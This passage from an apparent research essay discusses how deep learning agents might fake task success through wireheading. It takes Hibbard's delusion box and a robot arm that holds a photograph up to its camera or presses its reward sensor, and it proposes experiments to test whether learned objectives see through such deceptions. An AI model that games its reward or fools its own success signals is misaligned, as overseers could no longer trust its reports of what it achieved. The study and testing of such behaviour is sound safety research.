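Hibbard's agent did not use the delusion box because its utility referred to a variable that its model kept separate from its observations. A deep agent would need a model that represents the block separately from pictures of it. As in the gridworld, training on prediction encourages this separation only if the recordings show the real scene reappearing after a deception. Even when trained on such recordings, an encoder that reads single images can't distinguish the block from a photograph that convincingly fills its view.

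The objective must also attach to the right part of the model, which depends on the source of the labels. A reward head trained on the corner sensor will learn to disregard the photograph if the recordings include it, because the sensor stays at 0 while the camera shows a delivered block. It can't learn to disregard the gripper pressing on the sensor, because that is labeled 1. A planner given a goal image gains nothing by pressing the sensor, but the camera is its only evidence of success, so nothing in its data marks the photograph as false.

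An agent that learns both its encoder and its objective from the same observations therefore gets little protection from Hibbard's argument. Some objective on its history could still be right. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function of the whole history can avoid the problem whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, because the function can give reward only for that policy's actions. But a designer who knew that policy would not need the reward function. The hard part is learning such an objective from data that gives real and fake successes the same label.

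A second instrument helps because the agent would have to fool both. If a planner required both a low goal-image cost and a high predicted sensor reward, an arm couldn't meet the conditions by only holding up the photograph or only pressing the sensor, but it could by doing both at once. Hibbard's scheme is still useful for stating what the objective should refer to, but for networks the protection has to come from evidence that the agent can't produce for itself.

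### Scenes in which the signal lies

The decisive test needs a simulated table on which the arm can push the block, press the sensor, or hold a picture up to the camera. Before any planning, researchers would use the objective to score four kinds of scene, with the block in the corner or elsewhere and the signals accurate or false. An objective tied to the world would give both scenes with the block in the corner a good score and the other two a bad one. An objective tied to observations would give a good score whenever the signals show the block in the corner. REALab, a 2020 framework for experiments on tampering, could be a starting point.

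One group of agents would train on recordings without false signals, and another on recordings that include photographs, with labels taken from the block's true position. Both groups should include encoders that read single images and encoders with memory. The test scenes should contain a trick that neither group has seen, such as a screen beside the table that plays a film of the delivered block. If agents trained on photographs also gave the film a bad score, they would have learned something about the block that carries over to new deceptions, and Hibbard's claim would hold for learned encoders in a useful form. If the film fooled them, designers would need accurate labels for every kind of deception in advance, even though a model-based utility was supposed to remove the need to list forbidden tricks.

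Finally, the planner should search for its own ways to fake the goal, with increasing search budgets and horizons, while the simulator records whether the block moves. Correct scores on prepared scenes would be weak evidence if a larger search kept finding fakes that the researchers hadn't thought of.
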